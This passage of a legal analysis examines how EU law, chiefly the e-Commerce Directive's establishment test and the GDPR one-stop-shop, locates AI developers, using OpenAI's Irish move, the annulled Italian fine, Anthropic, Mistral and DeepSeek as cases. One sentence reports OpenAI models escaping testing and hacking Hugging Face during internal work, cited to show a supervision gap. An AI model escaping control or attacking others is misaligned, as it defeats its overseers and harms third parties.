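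The rules are stricter for broadcasters partly based outside the EU. If a broadcaster has its head office in a member state but its editorial decisions are made outside the EU, that state has jurisdiction only if a significant part of the relevant workforce operates there. A broadcaster that meets none of these criteria may still fall under the law of the state from which it sends its signal up to a satellite, or of a state whose satellite capacity it uses. Equipment counts only as a last resort, so that some state can supervise channels that would otherwise fall under no state's jurisdiction.

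These criteria apply to the Dublin company only by analogy, because a chatbot isn't a television channel. Someone would have to decide what counts as an editorial decision, and the obvious candidates are the choices of how a model should behave and when to release it. The Dublin company makes those choices at its head office, where its whole workforce is based, so all the criteria point to Ireland.

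### Corporate tax

A server can count as a place of business on its own under tax treaties. Most of these treaties follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which a state may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a fixed place of business through which it works.

The OECD's official commentary distinguishes a website from the server that holds it. A website is software and data, so it can't be a place. A server is a physical object in a particular place, and it can be a permanent establishment even with no employees on site. The company must have the server at its own disposal, which normally means owning or leasing it and operating it. Paying another company to host a website isn't enough. The server must also perform a core part of the business, not just preparatory or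 auxiliary tasks such as advertising or collecting information. Britain recorded its disagreement, saying a server alone could not be a permanent establishment for an online retailer.

The Dublin company uses machines that the cloud company operates, so it probably has no permanent establishment in Germany or Sweden. If the Dublin company leased its own racks in Frankfurt and ran them remotely from Dublin, Germany would have a good claim to tax part of its profits, because answering users' requests is the core of a chatbot business. The result under the e-Commerce Directive would be the same in both cases.

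### One company, five answers

| Test | Dublin office | Servers in Frankfurt and Stockholm | Users in Paris | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Commerce Directive | Establishment | Not an establishment | No effect, unless the company is evading French law | Ireland supervises the service |
| Data protection | Establishment | Not an establishment | French authority can take part in the case | Ireland leads |
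| VAT | Seat of the business | No fixed establishment without staff | Decide the tax on consumer sales | France receives the tax on consumer subscriptions |
| Broadcasting criteria, by analogy | Head office, decisions and workforce | No effect | No effect, unless the company is circumventing French rules | Ireland supervises |
| Corporate tax | Company is tax resident | Permanent establishment only if the company operates them itself | No effect | Ireland taxes the profits, and perhaps Germany and Sweden a share |

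The answers differ mainly because some legal consequences are easier to divide than others. Germany, Sweden and Ireland can each tax part of a company's profits, so tax law can allow several establishments and give weight to a machine. Supervision under a country-of-origin rule is much harder to split. A host state that wants a derogation must first ask the home state to act. This requirement assumes that the host state can identify the home state, according to *Electronic commerce and contractual obligations* (2024), the European Court of Justice's summary of its case law. The host state could not do so if the test produced three home states.

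Data protection law can use a low threshold for establishment because whether the law applies and which authority leads are separate questions. If one employee in Hungary is enough, the worst outcome is that a company has several establishments, and a further rule picks the main one. If the e-Commerce Directive used only Weltimmo's threshold, a company could choose its home state by hiring one representative there.

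The tests diverge further if the Dublin company hires a salesperson in Paris. For data protection, the company probably now has an establishment in France. For corporate tax, it may have a permanent establishment there if the salesperson regularly concludes contracts on its behalf. For VAT, it probably has no fixed establishment there, because one salesperson could hardly supply a chatbot. Under the e-Commerce Directive, Ireland is still the country of establishment, because the company would provide the service from Dublin even if the Paris desk were an establishment.

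In 2020 the French Conseil d'État found that an Irish online advertising company had a permanent establishment in France for corporate tax and a fixed establishment there for VAT, although the data centres were abroad. Staff at the company's French affiliate did most of the work on French contracts, while people in Ireland approved them. The later Berlin Chemie ruling may have narrowed the VAT finding. Neither finding would have made France the company's home state under the e-Commerce Directive, which excludes taxation. A developer should therefore expect different authorities to locate it in different countries at the same time, each correctly applying its own law.

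### Why servers don't count

The e-Commerce Directive excludes technology from the establishment test twice, once in the definition and once in the recital, so the exclusion is clearly deliberate. If servers decided the home state, a cloud company could change the law governing a customer's service by moving the workload from Frankfurt to Stockholm overnight, perhaps for cheaper electricity, without the customer knowing. A service that ran in both places would have two home states, and a developer that wanted a lenient regulator would only have to rent servers in that regulator's territory. A state could also make itself the home of every online service by requiring companies to keep local servers.

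The words "in themselves" mean that technology can still count towards an establishment. In Cadbury Schweppes, equipment was evidence of a real business, along with premises and staff. If the Dublin company sent ten engineers to Frankfurt to run its own machines there permanently, it would have a good case that it also had a German establishment. The authorities would then have to decide which office provides the chatbot, and they could not do so based on where the machines are.

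This approach had only a small drawback in 2000, when a web shop could run on a few computers. For a frontier developer, computing is one of the largest expenses, and the data centre is the part of the business that an inspector can most easily find. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide and takes years to move. A company can more easily arrange the facts that the Directive relies on, because it decides who signs off a release and which office its engineers report to. An authority in another state may have only the company's word for how the work is divided.

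German officials could enter the Frankfurt data centre, but Ireland would supervise the service running inside it, and Germany could restrict that service only through a derogation. If a company had a large data centre in Frankfurt but no office anywhere in the EU, it would have no home state, and every member state could apply its own law to it. If it then opened a European office to avoid this, it would not have to put that office in Germany just because its servers were there.

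## What happened when OpenAI set up in Ireland during an investigation?

A company with no office in the EU can face the authorities of every member state at once, until it opens an office in one of them. OpenAI opened one in Ireland while Italy was investigating ChatGPT under the GDPR. Italy still fined the company €15m, but in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because Ireland had jurisdiction over the case by the time Italy imposed it.

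### How data protection law picks a lead authority

Article 55 of the GDPR gives each national authority power on its own territory. Under the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56, the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases.

Article 4(16) defines the main establishment as the place of the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that office counts instead. A company that has its European head office in Dublin but makes these decisions in Paris would therefore answer mainly to the French authority.

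It was unclear how this applied to a company that makes such decisions in California. France asked the European Data Protection Board, which answered in Opinion 04/2024, adopted on 13 February 2024. A European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and can have them carried out. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment, and each national authority can act against it. The company has to prove where it makes the decisions.

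Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish company two days later. OpenAI had only one EU establishment, so there were no offices to compare, and France's question had concerned companies with several establishments. This may leave a gap, because since Weltimmo a company has needed very little to be established in a member state. If one small office automatically brings a lead authority, a developer can choose its authority by choosing where to open that office. Older guidelines endorsed by the Board do not permit "forum shopping", and authorities can disregard a claimed headquarters where nobody really makes decisions about data. Nobody asked the court in Rome to examine this. Italy accepted the Irish recognition and disputed only its effect on older violations.

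### From the emergency order to the fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and last four payment card digits of some subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, describes the incident in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI.

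OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish authority on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, although it had no company in Ireland yet. It formed OpenAI Ireland Ltd. the next day. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had been preparing the Irish company before the bug appeared, and that it had assumed Ireland would pass the report on. The Garante replied that a company without an EU establishment had to report to every authority whose residents the breach affected.

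On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. These included explaining its use of personal data in training, letting people object to that use, asking users their age, and running an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

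The Garante did not send OpenAI its formal charges until 26 January 2024, ten months after the emergency order. By then OpenAI had opened a Dublin office and, in late December, emailed European users about a change due on 15 February, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. From that date the Irish company would provide ChatGPT in Europe and act as data controller, the company legally responsible for users' data. On 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Italian charges, the Irish authority told OpenAI that it recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment.

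OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was formed in March 2023, although some accounts, including Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) and one passage of the Rome judgment, date it to February 2024. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that incorporating a company does not by itself create an establishment under the GDPR. If it did, Ireland would have had the lead regulator from March 2023, and Italy could not have opened its case in January 2024.

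The Garante adopted decision 755 on 2 November 2024. It fined OpenAI €15m and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to Italy, identify a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, inform people properly, check users' ages, or run the 2023 campaign as ordered.

Because Ireland was now the lead authority, the Garante divided the violations. It kept those it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. For example, it kept OpenAI's failure to report the breach, which was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed. It sent Ireland the question of whether the company's interest in building its models can justify training on personal data at all, because that was a continuing matter.

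### Two readings of the same opinion

OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's court of first instance (the Tribunale di Roma) on ten grounds. The first was that Italy no longer had the power to decide. Both sides relied on the Board's Opinion 8/2019, which covers cases where a company's main or single establishment changes while the case is under way. Under the opinion, a company that creates an EU establishment during a case comes under the one-stop-shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. According to the opinion, the question of a change in establishment arises "mainly" with continuing violations.

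The Garante took this to mean that only cases about continuing violations move to the new lead authority. It reasoned that Italy was competent when OpenAI failed to report the breach, because no lead authority existed then, and that OpenAI's later move to Dublin should not change who judges a finished violation. OpenAI replied that the opinion contains no such limit and that the rules in force on the day of the decision should determine who may decide. It added that the line between finished and continuing violations is so vague that it gives an authority too much discretion.

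In judgment 4153/2026 of 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) agreed with OpenAI. The judge read "mainly" as describing frequency. A company's establishment is more likely to change during a long violation than a short one, but it can also change after a short one, while the authority is still working on the case.

The judge took the cut-off from the Board's opinion, under which a change of establishment stops mattering once an authority has adopted a final decision. The Board chose that moment because it is an objective date, makes it more likely that the deciding authority can enforce its decision, and reduces the risk that two authorities both claim the lead or that none does. The judge added that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine what a company had done, and for how long, to tell whether the authority had any power to act. Italy had opened its case lawfully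 in January 2024, but should have transferred it to Ireland in February.

The judge found no exception that would allow the fine to stand. Under the exceptions, a national authority keeps a case that concerns only its own residents, can take provisional measures when the matter is urgent, and can act if the lead authority declines to. The other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

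The Garante's reading had some support from the Board's ChatGPT taskforce. The Cross-Border Data Forum article cites a footnote in the taskforce's May 2024 report, according to which authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements. The footnote leaves open what should happen to cases about infringements that have ended.

Each possible cut-off has a cost.

| Cut-off | Who judges the unreported breach | Main cost |
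|---|---|---|
| End of the violation | Italy | Authorities must classify each violation first and may end up splitting one case |
| Opening of proceedings | Italy | A company that has just set up in the EU may still face a dozen older cases |
| Final decision, as the court held | Ireland, if its power reaches back that far | A company can move a pending case by setting up in another state |

Under the court's rule, Italy had little chance of keeping the case once it had sent its charges. OpenAI's written defence arrived on 11 March, more than three weeks after the Irish recognition. To avoid losing the case, the Garante would have had to bring charges much earlier in 2023.

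The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It accepted the first ground and did not examine the other nine, including those on the breach, the legal basis for training, age checks and the size of the fine. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746m fine because it found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, but it largely upheld the findings of violations.

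### What Italy and Ireland have done since

The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. PPC Land reported that an appeal was still possible in early June 2026, and no appeal appears to have been reported since. The Garante's website describes decision 755 as "temporarily" removed because of the judgment. A single judge issued the judgment at first instance, and it doesn't bind courts in other member states.

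Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can act on alleged violations that predate OpenAI's establishment there. Theodore Christakis, a law professor, and Giulio Monga, a data protection lawyer, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The judgment held that Italy could not act but did not show that Ireland could, so perhaps no authority can now act on the launch period. They want the EU Court of Justice to settle the point. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a commentary by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that Ireland will deal with the alleged violations.

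The gap is possible, but the argument for it is not conclusive. Article 56 sets no starting date for the lead authority's power over a company's cross-border processing. Under Opinion 8/2019, the lead authority continues the case it receives, which would make little sense if it could not consider earlier events. Ireland could also rely on Article 55 to act for its own residents, as Italy did for Italians.

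Ireland has already handled one complaint that began before the recognition. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI which of their personal data it held and had used in training, and in October they complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the answer. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024. The Commission first wrote to OpenAI almost six months later, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

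In October 2024 OpenAI supplied the complainant's data and some information about how it trains its models. The complainant, still dissatisfied, invoked their right to object to training on their data. OpenAI replied in November that it could not search its training data by person, because the data has no index linking text to people. It could search for a particular identifier, such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The Irish authority later asked the complainant to say if they were unhappy with the outcome, received no reply, and closed the case as amicably resolved in May 2025. A failure to answer a request lasts until the company answers, so the case does not show that Ireland can punish violations that have already ended.

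This appears to be the only outcome concerning OpenAI that Ireland has published, and it doesn't seem to have announced a formal inquiry into the company, though it may be doing more in private. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary form of supervision, separate from formal inquiries, in which the commission's staff discuss AI products with companies before launch. These discussions can change a product early, but they seldom produce a public decision that an Italian user or the Garante could examine.

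### DeepSeek and Grok

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU establishment and so fell outside the one-stop-shop. In January 2025 the Garante asked it how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, much as it had done with OpenAI two years earlier. There was no lead authority to consult, and Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel. Each can fine the company, but it has no European subsidiary from which to collect.

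Christakis and Monga ask what would happen if DeepSeek set up in a member state and gained recognition a month before one of the authorities investigating it imposed a fine. Under the Rome court's reasoning, all the pending cases would move to the new lead authority. In return, DeepSeek would need a real establishment, with staff and assets that an authority could reach, and could no longer claim to be outside European law.

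The Irish authority has also acted quickly against an AI developer for which it is the lead authority. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X, whose European company is in Dublin, from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. The Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025 and another in February 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

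Italy stopped ChatGPT within ten days of the bug, and Ireland obtained a halt to Grok's training within weeks. Italy took more than nineteen months to issue its fine, which gave OpenAI time to acquire a lead authority. A host authority also keeps the power to issue urgent orders after a company has set up elsewhere, and Norway used such an order to temporarily ban Meta's targeted advertising. Setting up in Ireland therefore protects a developer more from foreign fines for past conduct than from foreign orders to stop.

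### Arbitrage, or the system working as written?

Those who see regulatory arbitrage can point to the dates and the result. OpenAI formed the company four days after the breach and made it responsible for European users twenty days after Italy sent its charges. It then used the Irish recognition to defeat the only final GDPR decision by any European authority about ChatGPT's launch. ITPro saw the change of controller as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies that their choice of country, and how quickly they gain recognition there, is "a strategic lever for risk management". Since the GDPR is the same everywhere, any arbitrage could only be in enforcement, and Ireland's earlier record on large technology companies gives the suspicion some basis.

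But some of the dates are also evidence against this. OpenAI formed the Irish company six days before Italy's emergency order, so it was not reacting to that order. It had reported to the Irish authority on 23 March, before it had an Irish company, which supports its claim that it was already planning one. OpenAI also announced the February change before Italy sent its charges, though it had known since March 2023 that Italy was investigating. The one-stop-shop is meant to give a company a single authority, and regulators wanted OpenAI to have a European base. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, their investigations added to the pressure on OpenAI and other AI companies to establish one.

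The early report to Dublin also shows that OpenAI expected Ireland to be its regulator before it had any legal right to that arrangement. It may have wanted a lenient authority, or just a single authority in an English-speaking country where other American companies had already settled. PPC Land's analysis of the judgment (2026) notes that the court made no finding on intent. The published copy of the Garante's decision leaves out several points of OpenAI's defence on the breach, and OpenAI's internal discussions are not public.

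On balance, the evidence suggests that OpenAI set up in Ireland, the usual choice, to have a single European regulator rather than to escape an Italian fine. The court's rule would have given it the same advantage even if its motives had been worse. OpenAI's correspondence with the Irish authority between March 2023 and February 2024 might make those motives clearer. It should show when OpenAI first asked for recognition and what it said about who in Dublin would decide how it used Europeans' data.

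## Where would the test place a developer spread across several clouds?

The fixed establishment test works for most AI developers because it depends on where people run the service, not where the machines are. It is harder to apply when an American group sells to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, which is a very common arrangement. If the subsidiary provides the service, Irish law governs it and other member states can act only case by case. If the American parent provides it, the internal market clause does not protect it, and every member state can apply its own law.

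### Anthropic's contracts and machines

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the place of incorporation and San Francisco as the head office. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, lists the same details.

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, not with its affiliates. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers in those countries and Britain also contract with the Irish company, while business customers everywhere else contract with the American parent, Anthropic, PBC. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*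 (2026) identifies the Irish company as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU.

The arrangement for businesses is fairly new. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from 1 May 2024, every business customer signed with the parent company. The group later changed which company its European customers sign with by publishing new terms. It also has subsidiaries in France and Germany, according to its *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice*.

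Anthropic rents machines owned by other companies, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 it also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5bn for computing through 2029, according to the prospectus cited in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic's own software divides the work among four families of chips in the different clouds. The company is also arranging its own data centres, but partners will find the buildings and power, run the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic.

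Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and the prospectus put its future commitments at $542bn to $567bn. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing a week later raised them to $895.4bn. Anthropic spent $5bn on short-term computing in a single quarter, so it can evidently find extra machines at short notice.

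Most of the sites reporters have located are in the United States, though the accounts are second-hand. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, compiled in June 2026 before the prospectus appeared, places a group of Google chips in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A company set up for the purpose would borrow about $36bn to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, adds a SpaceX site in Memphis and reports sites on three continents in all.

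When someone in Lisbon asks Claude a question, their contract is with Anthropic's Irish company, and Anthropic's head office is in California. The answer may come from a chip that a finance company owns, in a building that another company runs. OpenAI's position is similar. Its Irish company has provided ChatGPT in Europe since February 2024, and OpenAI rents machines from several cloud companies.

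### One training run in several places

A developer can also split a single training run between sites. In one common method, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange their calculated changes and apply the average to every copy, so that the copies become identical again.

Exchanging changes to the weights between sites is the hard part, because it can take as long as copying the whole model, or about 13 minutes for a trillion weights on a ten-gigabit line. If a training step takes five seconds, the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting. Developers get around this by using private links with far greater capacity, or by letting each site train alone for a hundred steps or more before averaging the results.

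Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, across several data centres. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, organised the training of a much smaller model, INTELLECT-1, using about thirty contributors' machines on three continents.

When a training run is spread across several clouds, every site ends up with the same weights, so no single site is the place of training. A law that applies wherever training happens would apply at every site, and a law that applies only at the main site might have no main site to apply to. The fixed establishment test avoids this problem because it depends on where the people work rather than on the location of the data centres. The engineers who start the run, monitor it and decide when to stop usually work in one or two offices.

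A developer that serves its model from several clouds is no harder to place. Anthropic's software can send a Portuguese user's request to Amazon's chips in the morning and Google's in the afternoon, while the same people remain responsible for the service. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) also lets the company bring in new outside firms to handle customers' data after giving notice, and customers have fifteen days to object. If the location of machines decided the home state, each new firm could change which country supervised Claude.

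### Ireland or San Francisco?

The case for Ireland is that Anthropic Ireland is the provider. Article 2(b) of the European Union's e-Commerce Directive defines a provider as "any natural or legal person providing an information society service". Anthropic Ireland is a legal person and has the contract with the user. Under Recital 19, authorities look for the centre of a provider's activities only where one provider has several establishments and it is hard to tell which of them provides the service. The San Francisco office belongs to the parent, so it is not an establishment of the Irish company. If the Irish company's only office is in Dublin and people there do real work, Ireland is the home state, and authorities do not need to compare Dublin with California.

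The EU treaties support the same conclusion. They give freedom of establishment to companies formed under a member state's law, whoever owns the shares, so an Irish company with an American parent has the same right to it as one with Irish shareholders. In *Cadbury Schweppes*, a 2006 tax case, it did not matter that the British parent could have done the Dublin subsidiary's work itself.

The Court of Justice has also treated the Irish subsidiaries of American groups as established in Ireland. Google, Meta and Airbnb all relied on the internal market clause in the cases about the Austrian and Italian laws, although their parents develop much of their technology in California. Those judgments are weak precedents here, because nobody seriously argued that the companies were established elsewhere. But judges would know that a ruling that Anthropic's European service is based in San Francisco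 would also cast doubt on whether those companies are established in Ireland.

The case for San Francisco starts with what the user pays for, which is the model's answers. The leaders run the group from California. If staff there also build the model, decide how it should behave, choose when to release a new version and arrange the computing, then California is where the company pursues the activity, in the words of recital 19. On this view, the Irish company sells access to a service that somebody else runs.

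The Directive's preference for supervision at the source strengthens this argument. An Irish inspector who wants to know how Anthropic tested a model may have to ask a company in Dublin to ask its parent in San Francisco, 8,000 kilometres away. If the clause is justified by the home authority's closeness to the facts, that justification is weak in such a case.

Some of Anthropic's own documents are consistent with the San Francisco reading. Under the consumer terms, the services are "owned, operated, and provided by us and, where applicable, our Providers", and "Providers" include the Irish company's affiliates. The parent may therefore provide part of the service even though users have no contract with it. The staff privacy notice also makes the parent and the local company jointly responsible for deciding how to use the personal data of European employees and applicants. That notice does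 not concern Claude, so it is only a hint about how independent the local companies are.

A host state's powers differ greatly under the two readings. If Ireland is the home state, Portugal cannot apply a general law on chatbot safety tests to Claude and has to rely on the derogation. If the provider is in San Francisco, it comes from a third country, and Portugal can apply that law from the first day, as far as other EU law allows.

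The corporate form may decide between them. Suppose that Anthropic had served Europeans through a Dublin branch of the American company instead of a subsidiary. A branch is not a separate legal person, so one provider would have establishments in both Dublin and San Francisco. An authority would then have to decide which establishment provides Claude, and there would be a strong case for San Francisco. The same Dublin staff could bring the service under Irish supervision if they worked for a subsidiary, but leave it open to 27 national laws if they worked for a branch.

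Critics of the Irish reading can fairly call this formalism. Defenders can answer that a separate company has its own directors, accounts and assets, so an authority has somebody to fine. The e-Commerce Directive also has no concept of a corporate group. When EU legislators defined the main establishment in data protection law, they included a test of who makes the decisions. The Directive contains no such test, and a court would need a good reason to add one.

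A compromise is to treat both companies as providers. The Irish company provides Claude to users, and the parent provides the running model to the Irish company. Portugal could then try to apply its testing law to the parent, which the clause does not protect. This would probably fail if the law stopped the parent from running Claude for Portuguese users, because that would restrict the Irish company's service, which Article 3(2) forbids. A duty on the parent that left the Irish service untouched, such as sending Portugal its test results, would have a better chance. No court appears to have ruled on such a duty.

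Under the Directive's present wording, the test would more likely place the developer in Ireland, provided that the Dublin office does real work on the European service. Terms of service cannot prove that it does. An authority would want to know how many people in Dublin work on Claude, whether they can delay or withdraw a release in Europe, and whether they can see test results without asking permission. If they have neither power, the Irish company looks like a sales office. If hardly anyone works there, it is a letterbox company of the kind the Court described in *Cadbury Schweppes*, and the test should place the developer in San Francisco.

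### Reaching the trainer through the seller

Even if Ireland is clearly the home state, it has only partial control over the developer. Article 3(1) makes Ireland responsible for the online services that the Irish company provides. Ireland could require chatbot providers to hold records of certain safety tests. The Irish company would then have to get the records from its parent or stop offering the chatbot, and the parent would probably hand them over to avoid losing the whole EU market. Ireland can influence training in this way without having any authority in California.

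This works only for duties that Ireland can attach to the sale. A duty to protect the weights from theft is hard to enforce against a company that may not hold them. The same is true of a duty to report a large training run, which may finish months before the Irish company has anything to sell.

Models that the group never sells are further out of reach. If a developer uses its most capable model only internally, for research or writing code, that model involves no online service and so has no home state under the Directive. The OpenAI models that escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during the company's own work, without any request from a European customer. A country-of-origin rule copied from the Directive would not have made any European authority responsible for preventing that.

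Proponents of such a rule could reply that the Directive was never meant to regulate research and that the United States can supervise American laboratories. That division of labour is reasonable as long as the American rules are adequate, but the rule would give Europeans a supervisor for the chatbot and leave supervision of the model's development to another government.

### A European developer that rents machines abroad

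The test works best for a developer whose managers and engineers are in the EU. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the American cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, for their help with computing. Mistral's main research team is in Paris, and the company that trains the models also sells them, so France is its home state wherever the machines are.

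France can therefore supervise both the seller and the trainer. It can demand the records of a training run in Italy or the United States from the people in Paris who ran it. It could also require a company established in France to report large training runs wherever they take place, which would close the gap left by a law that covers only training in France.

French inspectors still cannot enter the data centre. If they suspect that the records are wrong, they need help from the authorities where the machines are, or from the cloud company. Articles 3 and 19 of the Directive give EU states a basis for asking one another to act or share information, but they provide no such basis for a site in Texas.

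A rented site could become a second establishment if Mistral sent a permanent team to run it. France would probably remain the home state for the chatbot, because the team abroad would maintain the machines while staff in Paris ran the service. The home state would be less certain if the company moved half of its model developers to the new site, since neither office would then clearly be the centre of its activities.

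### A Chinese developer with no European office

A Chinese company that serves Europeans from Hangzhou has no home state in the EU, even if it rents servers in Frankfurt, so every member state can apply its own law to the service.

This is legally the most heavily regulated of the five positions, but it may be the least supervised in practice. A state can order such a company to stop, as Italy did with DeepSeek, but would struggle to collect a fine. It can ask network operators to block the website and app stores to remove the app, which may reduce ordinary use but won't stop determined users.

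Some Chinese developers do follow European rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained on. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. ByteDance owns TikTok, which has a large Dublin office, so it had more reason than most to comply. DeepSeek's summary earned a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, but the company did publish one, less than two years after telling Italy that European law did not apply to it.

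An office in Europe does not guarantee compliance either. The same survey found no summary for 46 models, including models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. That count is preliminary, and enforcement began only in August 2026. Still, compliance seems to depend on more than having an office that an inspector could visit.

### A model sold through a cloud company's platform

Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud platform instead of directly from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all offer Claude on their platforms alongside other developers' models. Applying the test then requires identifying a home state for each company in the chain.

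Suppose a Madrid company builds a homework app for children that runs on Claude, bought through Amazon's platform, and a child in Lisbon uses it. Spain is the home state for the app. Luxembourg is the home state for the platform, because Amazon's European cloud company is there. The Madrid company may also have a contract with Anthropic Ireland, since the terms Anthropic (2024) wrote for business customers on Amazon's platform made the Irish company the contracting party for those in the European Economic Area. Ireland could then be the home state for what the Irish company supplies.

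If the app gives the child dangerous advice about dieting, Portugal has to ask Spain to act, because the app is the only one of these services that reaches the child. Spain can make the Madrid company add a filter or withdraw the app. But if the fault lies in the model, Spain is only a host state towards Amazon's Luxembourg company and Anthropic's Irish one, so it has to ask Luxembourg and Ireland to act. No user is complaining to either government, and the people who could retrain the model are in California.

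Each authority could correctly conclude that the company it supervises had done nothing wrong. The Madrid company did not make the model, Amazon did not choose how it behaves, and Anthropic's Irish company never had the child as a customer. The contracts between these businesses may settle who pays for the harm, but they are private and make no one responsible for finding the fault.

The chain also brings some supervision back to Europe. In January 2025 Amazon and Microsoft began offering on their platforms a DeepSeek model whose weights anyone may download. A European business that uses the model through either platform is buying from a cloud company with an EU home state. That state's authority can order the cloud company to stop offering the model, even though it has no power over DeepSeek.

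### Volunteers with scattered machines

The hardest developer to place would be a group of volunteers who train a model on machines in twenty countries. A group that gives its model away and earns nothing may not be engaged in the economic activity that Article 2(c) requires. A provider also has to be a natural or legal person, and an informal group is neither.

If nobody pursues an economic activity, there is no established provider and the clause does not apply. Each state can regulate the volunteers in its territory, but each volunteer does only a small part of the training, perhaps without knowing what the rest is for. A law that applies to anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power would miss all of them if each stayed below that amount.

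Real projects have more leadership than this, because somebody writes the training program, chooses the data and decides when the run is finished. For INTELLECT-1 that was Prime Intellect, and the test would place the project at its office in San Francisco. If the organisers had instead formed an association with a staffed office in Berlin and sold access to the finished model, Germany would be the home state. This would hold even if the association planned to dissolve after one run, because recital 19 accepts a company set up for a limited period.

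The small scale of volunteer training also makes the problem less urgent. INTELLECT-1 has ten billion weights, and its contributors supplied little more than a hundred advanced chips at any one time, whereas frontier developers train on many thousands. To match them, a volunteer group would need either a very large number of people with good chips or much better methods of training over slow connections. Researchers are actively working on such methods, so a rule meant to last should at least treat whoever organises the run as the developer.

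### Weights as goods or as a service

Copying weights to another data centre does not by itself change a developer's home state, because the weights are part of the technology behind the service.

Publishing the weights has a much larger effect, because other companies can then provide the service. A Lisbon start-up that downloads a Chinese model and offers it as a chatbot is a Portuguese provider, and Portuguese law applies in full to the chatbot. A Lisbon bank that runs the same model on its own computers for its own staff is not providing an online service. Portugal can regulate the bank, but no home state is responsible for the model. The original developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

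Host states have more freedom to regulate published model weights if the weights count as goods, and recital 21 mentions safety standards and labelling among the requirements left to them. Portugal could then require a safety test for any model file that a company distributes there, subject to the treaty rules on free movement of goods. If the weights are a service, only the publisher's home state could require one.

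EU law classifies downloads differently for different purposes. VAT law treats a download as an electronic service. In *Software Incubator* (2021), the Court of Justice held that supplying a program by download, for a fee and with a permanent licence, could be a "sale of goods" under the law on commercial agents. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

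The better analogy is probably a web shop that sells toasters. The coordinated field covers the shop's website, advertising and contracts, but not the safety of the toaster. A developer's download page would then be a service, while a rule about what the file can do on a customer's own machine would be a rule on goods. But the Directive's drafters seem to have had physical things in mind, since recital 21 also refers to delivery and transport. If every downloaded file were a good, host states could regulate foreign apps and e-books as goods too, and the clause would have little effect. A court might avoid this by treating only software that works independently of its publisher as a good.

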